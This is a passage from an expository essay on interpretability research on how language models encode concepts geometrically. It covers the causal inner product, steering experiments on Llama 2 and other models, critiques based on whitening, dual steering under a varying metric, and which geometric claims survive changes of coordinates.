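C⁻¹ is one of many inner products that satisfy these assumptions. The assumptions leave d numbers free, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them. In the miniature model, any matrix with rows (a, c) and (c, c) works if a > c > 0. The choice of a and c changes the angles between mixtures of the two concepts but not the directions of the two steering vectors.

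### Tests on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the estimate on Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors with 4,096 entries. They used 27 concepts with 4 to 63 word pairs each. Most were grammatical or semantic relations from a standard analogy test, and four were pairs of languages.

To test whether the differences between paired words are parallel, they left out one pair at a time and projected its difference onto the average difference of the other pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the projections were clearly larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats".

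Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. The average difference between French and Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not.

The steering experiment used 15 prompts for which the model's most likely continuation was "king". For the prompt "Long live the", adding 0.1 times the male–female steering vector made "Queen" the most likely continuation, and by 0.3 times the vector, "king" had dropped out of the top five. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while those of "King" against "king" stayed about the same.

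The output formula guarantees the steady rise, so the rise is not evidence of anything. The second result is more informative, because a push along an arbitrary vector could have changed capitalisation as well as gender. That result depends on the two concepts being perpendicular under C⁻¹.

The ordinary dot product did surprisingly well on the same model, with most separable concepts nearly perpendicular. C⁻¹ helped mainly with the concept of common versus rare words, which had large ordinary dot products with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, but the causal inner product still did.

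### Would random concepts be perpendicular too?

Whitening the output vectors (multiplying them by C^(−½)) turns the causal inner product into an ordinary dot product. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular, whether or not it is meaningful.

The argument is clearest for a model with no more tokens than dimensions. If its output vectors are linearly independent, whitening makes the difference between any two tokens exactly perpendicular to the difference between any other two. For example, "spoon" minus "gravel" would be perpendicular to "Tuesday" minus "lamp". Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so this holds only approximately. But with thousands of dimensions, even random directions are nearly perpendicular.

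In a follow-up study, Park and others examined categories such as mammals within animals. Golechha and colleagues added controls to that study, using five nonsense categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine"), opposite emotions, and output vectors from an untrained model. All produced much the same geometry as the real categories. Joy and sadness came out as unrelated rather than opposed.

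A reader of the critique commented that the words in each category also determine the axes, so both the original plots and the controls might look similar whatever the words were. If so, the controls show that the plots are uninformative, but they don't show that trained and untrained models have the same geometry.

The critique weakens the evidence from perpendicular concepts much more than the evidence from parallel differences. Whitening works against parallelism, because in the extreme case it would also make "queen" minus "king" perpendicular to "woman" minus "man". The alignment of differences within 26 concepts therefore can't be a by-product of whitening.

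Related concepts were not perpendicular in Park and colleagues' experiment. The ten verb relations formed a visible block, and so did the language pairs. Overlapping word lists could explain much of this. If all token vectors were perpendicular and had the same length, "accepts" minus "accept" would still have a cosine of ½ with "accepted" minus "accept", because both contain "accept". Similarly, English–French had a large inner product with French–German and French–Spanish but not with German–Spanish, which shares no language with it.

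Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, used a more demanding control. They mapped concept directions from one language to another using the best rotation, with and without whitening. They then replaced C with a fake covariance matrix that stretched space by the same amounts but in random directions. Over 17 models and four language pairs, the real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of comparisons and the fake in 51.0 per cent. The directions in C therefore gave no advantage. But whitening of either kind barely helped, so the task may be poorly suited to detecting an advantage. It also does not test whether C⁻¹ gives good steering vectors.

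Another result in the same study fits the causal inner product better. Token differences for a concept leaned towards directions in which output vectors vary a lot, while concept directions computed from activations leaned towards directions in which output vectors vary little. The formula v_W = C⁻¹u_W predicts this contrast, because C⁻¹ shrinks components with high variance and magnifies those with low variance. The evidence is only qualitative. Acharya and colleagues checked the token differences in four models, and the activation directions leaned further towards low-variance directions than random directions in 13 of 17 models. A better test would compare C⁻¹u_W with the measured mean difference for each concept.

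*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) takes near-zero causal inner products alone as a sign that concepts are approximately separable. The theory implies that separable concepts are perpendicular, but not the converse, and Golechha and colleagues' argument suggests that many other pairs will be perpendicular too. A near-zero value needs to be compared with the values for unrelated word pairs before it counts as evidence.

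The method also requires concepts that single tokens can express. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that no pair of tokens represents truthfulness, and that "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards as well as in gender. They instead average differences between activations, after dividing each difference by its length. The inner product determines these lengths, so it affects only how much weight each difference gets. If all the differences were parallel, the choice of inner product would not change the resulting direction.

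### A geometry that changes from point to point

C treats every token in the vocabulary equally, although at any given moment a model assigns almost all the probability to a few of them. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure a step by how much it changes the model's predictions. For a small step δ from h, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is about

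½ δᵀC(h)δ

Here C(h) is the covariance of the output vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The same step can therefore be long at one activation h and short at another. To turn a probe w into a small step δ, one solves C(h)δ = εw for a small number ε, so δ also depends on h.

In a toy model with two-dimensional activations h and a three-word vocabulary, "father", "mother" and "friend" have output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their initial probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the gender probe is (1, 0). Adding multiples of the probe to h raises the scores of "mother" and "friend" equally. By the time "mother" is nine times as likely as "father", the probability of "friend" has risen from 0.10 to 0.47.

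Solving C(h)δ = εw gives a first step along (0.9, −0.8) instead. If we recompute the direction after every small step, the probability of "friend" stays at 0.10 while probability moves from "father" to "mother". By the end, the direction is (0.9, −0.09), which is 36 degrees from the first step.

Park, Nief and colleagues call this dual steering. Let φ(h) be the average output vector, weighted by the current probabilities. Adding w to h is a mistake, in their view, because w is a probe and h is not the kind of vector one can add a probe to. They add it to φ(h):

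φ(h_t) = φ(h₀) + t·w

They prove that dual steering leads to the activation that changes the prediction least among all those with a given probe reading, if such an activation exists. If the distribution also factors cleanly into the concept and everything else, the same activation changes everything else least.

The equation can have no solution when the model's prediction is confident. If only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, for example, C(h) contains no variation in gender. The researchers therefore spread the probability over more words, then add a small multiple of the identity matrix to C(h).

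Dual steering generally preserved unrelated outputs better than simply adding the same direction, in tests on Gemma 3 4B for text and MetaCLIP 2 for matching pictures with captions. In one example, the goal was to change a verb to the third person after "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while simple addition temporarily boosted "to". In another, the goal was to change "cat" to "dog" in a caption, and simple addition temporarily ranked a picture of both animals first.

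The simple method did much better when the direction was the mean difference between activations. For several concepts, it also kept the overall change in unrelated outputs small, although the ranking of those outputs could shift. The transformation laws help explain why, since a mean difference is already a steering vector and can be added without conversion.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to earlier layers. If J is the Jacobian from the chosen layer to the last one, the effect of a step δ on the output is measured by ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀC(h)J and C(h) now evaluated at the final activation. The probe becomes Jᵀw. In GPT-2 Small, G differed from the nearest multiple of the identity matrix by more than 97 per cent at every layer examined, so equally long steps can have very different effects on the output.

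The experiments steered three kinds of verb ending and compared methods at the same change in the target concept. The table shows the median ratio of the other method's side effects to FishBack's. Side effects are changes in the relative probabilities of words outside the concept. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers.

| Model | Mean difference | Same procedure with the ordinary dot product |
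|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.22 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.77 | 2.45 |

The mean difference still had smaller side effects in about 30 per cent of cases. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the advantage over the ordinary dot product was no longer significant.

### A rescue or a concession?

In terms of φ, dual steering follows a straight path with the same direction from every starting point. This does not establish a global concept direction, because it follows from the output formula for any vector w, even a random one. A global concept direction also requires that one probe measure the concept correctly everywhere, which dual steering assumes. Park, Nief and colleagues found that this assumption does not hold exactly. At the same probe reading, steered activations usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural ones did.

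For steering, the varying metric is a smaller concession than it seems. In the three-word example, the fixed vector (4.28, −2.09) takes the model from the initial probabilities to the final ones, but "friend" rises to 0.15 on the way, and no fixed direction could hold it at 0.10 throughout. The encoding is not curved, since every log-odds is exactly linear in h, but the direction still has to change because probabilities must sum to 1.

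The 2023 and 2026 papers therefore disagree mainly about what steering should preserve. The 2023 paper treats a concept as unchanged if log-odds such as "King" against "king" stay constant, and a single vector can keep them constant from any starting point. The 2026 paper objects that probabilities can change a great deal while a particular log-odds stays fixed. This is a good reason to prefer dual steering as a tool, but not evidence against linear encoding.

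At earlier layers, both G and Jᵀw can change with the activation, so the probe and the step can each differ between contexts. Wang and colleagues' calculation applies to any differentiable network, however the network encodes its concepts. Its success therefore shows that local geometry matters for steering, but does not test the first two criteria.

### Claims that survive a change of coordinates

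Yao and colleagues propose a general rule for judging whether a geometric claim is legitimate. Researchers should specify the object they are describing, how they computed it, what they claim about it, and which changes of coordinates they regard as redescriptions of the same object. These changes form a group, meaning that one can combine and reverse them. The claim must stay true under every change in the group, and the group must include every change the architecture allows that leaves the network's function the same.

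Each attention head computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and their dot product determines how much information passes between the two tokens. If we multiply all keys by an invertible matrix and all queries by its inverse transpose, every q·k stays the same, and so does the model's output.

The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Tripling the second entry of every key and dividing the second entry of every query by three gives the keys (1, 3) and (1, −3), which are 143 degrees apart. Dividing the keys' second entry by three and tripling the queries' instead puts the keys 37 degrees apart. All three versions of the model give the same outputs for the same inputs, so the angle between two keys is not a property of the function the model computes.

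Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries of queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position. This allows fewer changes of coordinates, but one can still rotate and rescale each pair separately. Rescaling two pairs differently alters the angles between keys.

The problem can affect practical methods such as KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys based on their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model with identical outputs. They suggest instead measuring the distance between two keys by the average of [q·(k₁ − k₂)]² over the queries that occur in use. This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and it is the same in every version. The queries supply the inner product for the keys, much as output vectors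 supply one for final activations.

One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in it are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that researchers who want to claim more must show that the angles recur across training runs. Another objection is that anyone can satisfy the rule by counting very few changes of coordinates as redescriptions. They answer that a claim's strength depends on the largest group of changes under which it still holds. A claim that differences are parallel holds under all invertible linear changes, so in this sense it is stronger than a claim that two concepts are perpendicular.

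### Why not allow curved coordinates?

If linear changes of coordinates are harmless redescriptions, one might ask why nonlinear changes should not count as redescriptions too. A nonlinear change could straighten the arc in the curved toy model.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show the problem using causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher looks for a reversible map from activations to new coordinates, some of which should hold the algorithm's intermediate values. The researcher then replaces one of those values with its value from another input and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

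"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that if the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's intermediate values can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Each activation then determines the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value even if the network never does. Another assumption is that the later layers can produce every possible output from some activation. After an intermediate value is changed, the reverse map can therefore return an activation that gives the required output.

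In experiments on language models with random weights, nonlinear maps predicted the effects of interventions with 100 per cent accuracy on a task of identifying which of two people receives something. The models could not do this task, so the accuracy came from the maps. Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this problem, but it also excludes any information that a network encodes nonlinearly.

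As training progressed, Sutter and colleagues could reach perfect accuracy with simpler maps. A simple map that works on a trained network but fails on an untrained one is therefore still evidence, although they see no principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy.

The best argument for giving the network's own coordinates special status is that its layers read and write activations by matrix multiplication. One can often absorb a linear change of coordinates into the neighbouring weights and get another network of the same kind, but absorbing a general nonlinear change would require new components. Straight lines and sums therefore have a role in the network's computation that arbitrary curves don't.

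Some parts of a network permit fewer changes of coordinates than others. Many transformers rescale each residual-stream activation by its length, so rotating the stream's coordinates leaves the output unchanged, but stretching one axis would usually alter it. The table compares the changes that different parts of a network permit.

| Part of the network | Linear changes that weights can absorb | What keeps its meaning |
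|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys without rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix | Straight lines, sums and query–key dot products |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | Separate rotation and rescaling of each pair of entries | The same, plus the division into pairs |
| Residual stream with length normalisation | Rotations, reflections and overall rescaling | Angles and relative lengths |
| Outputs of ReLU units | Reordering and positive rescaling of units | Individual units |

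Ordinary cosines in the residual stream are therefore better justified than those between keys. In arguing that training cannot single out an inner product, Park and colleagues treat the final activation as an unrestricted function of the text, but in a real transformer the length normalisation just before it restricts that function. Training can also favour some coordinates over others. Park and colleagues suggest that initialisation or an implicit regularising effect may have made Llama 2's output vectors vary about equally in all directions, which would explain why the ordinary dot product did so well there. But a cosine can keep its meaning under every permitted change of coordinates and still be unrelated to how later layers use a concept. In GPT-2 Small, for example, steps of equal length have very unequal effects.
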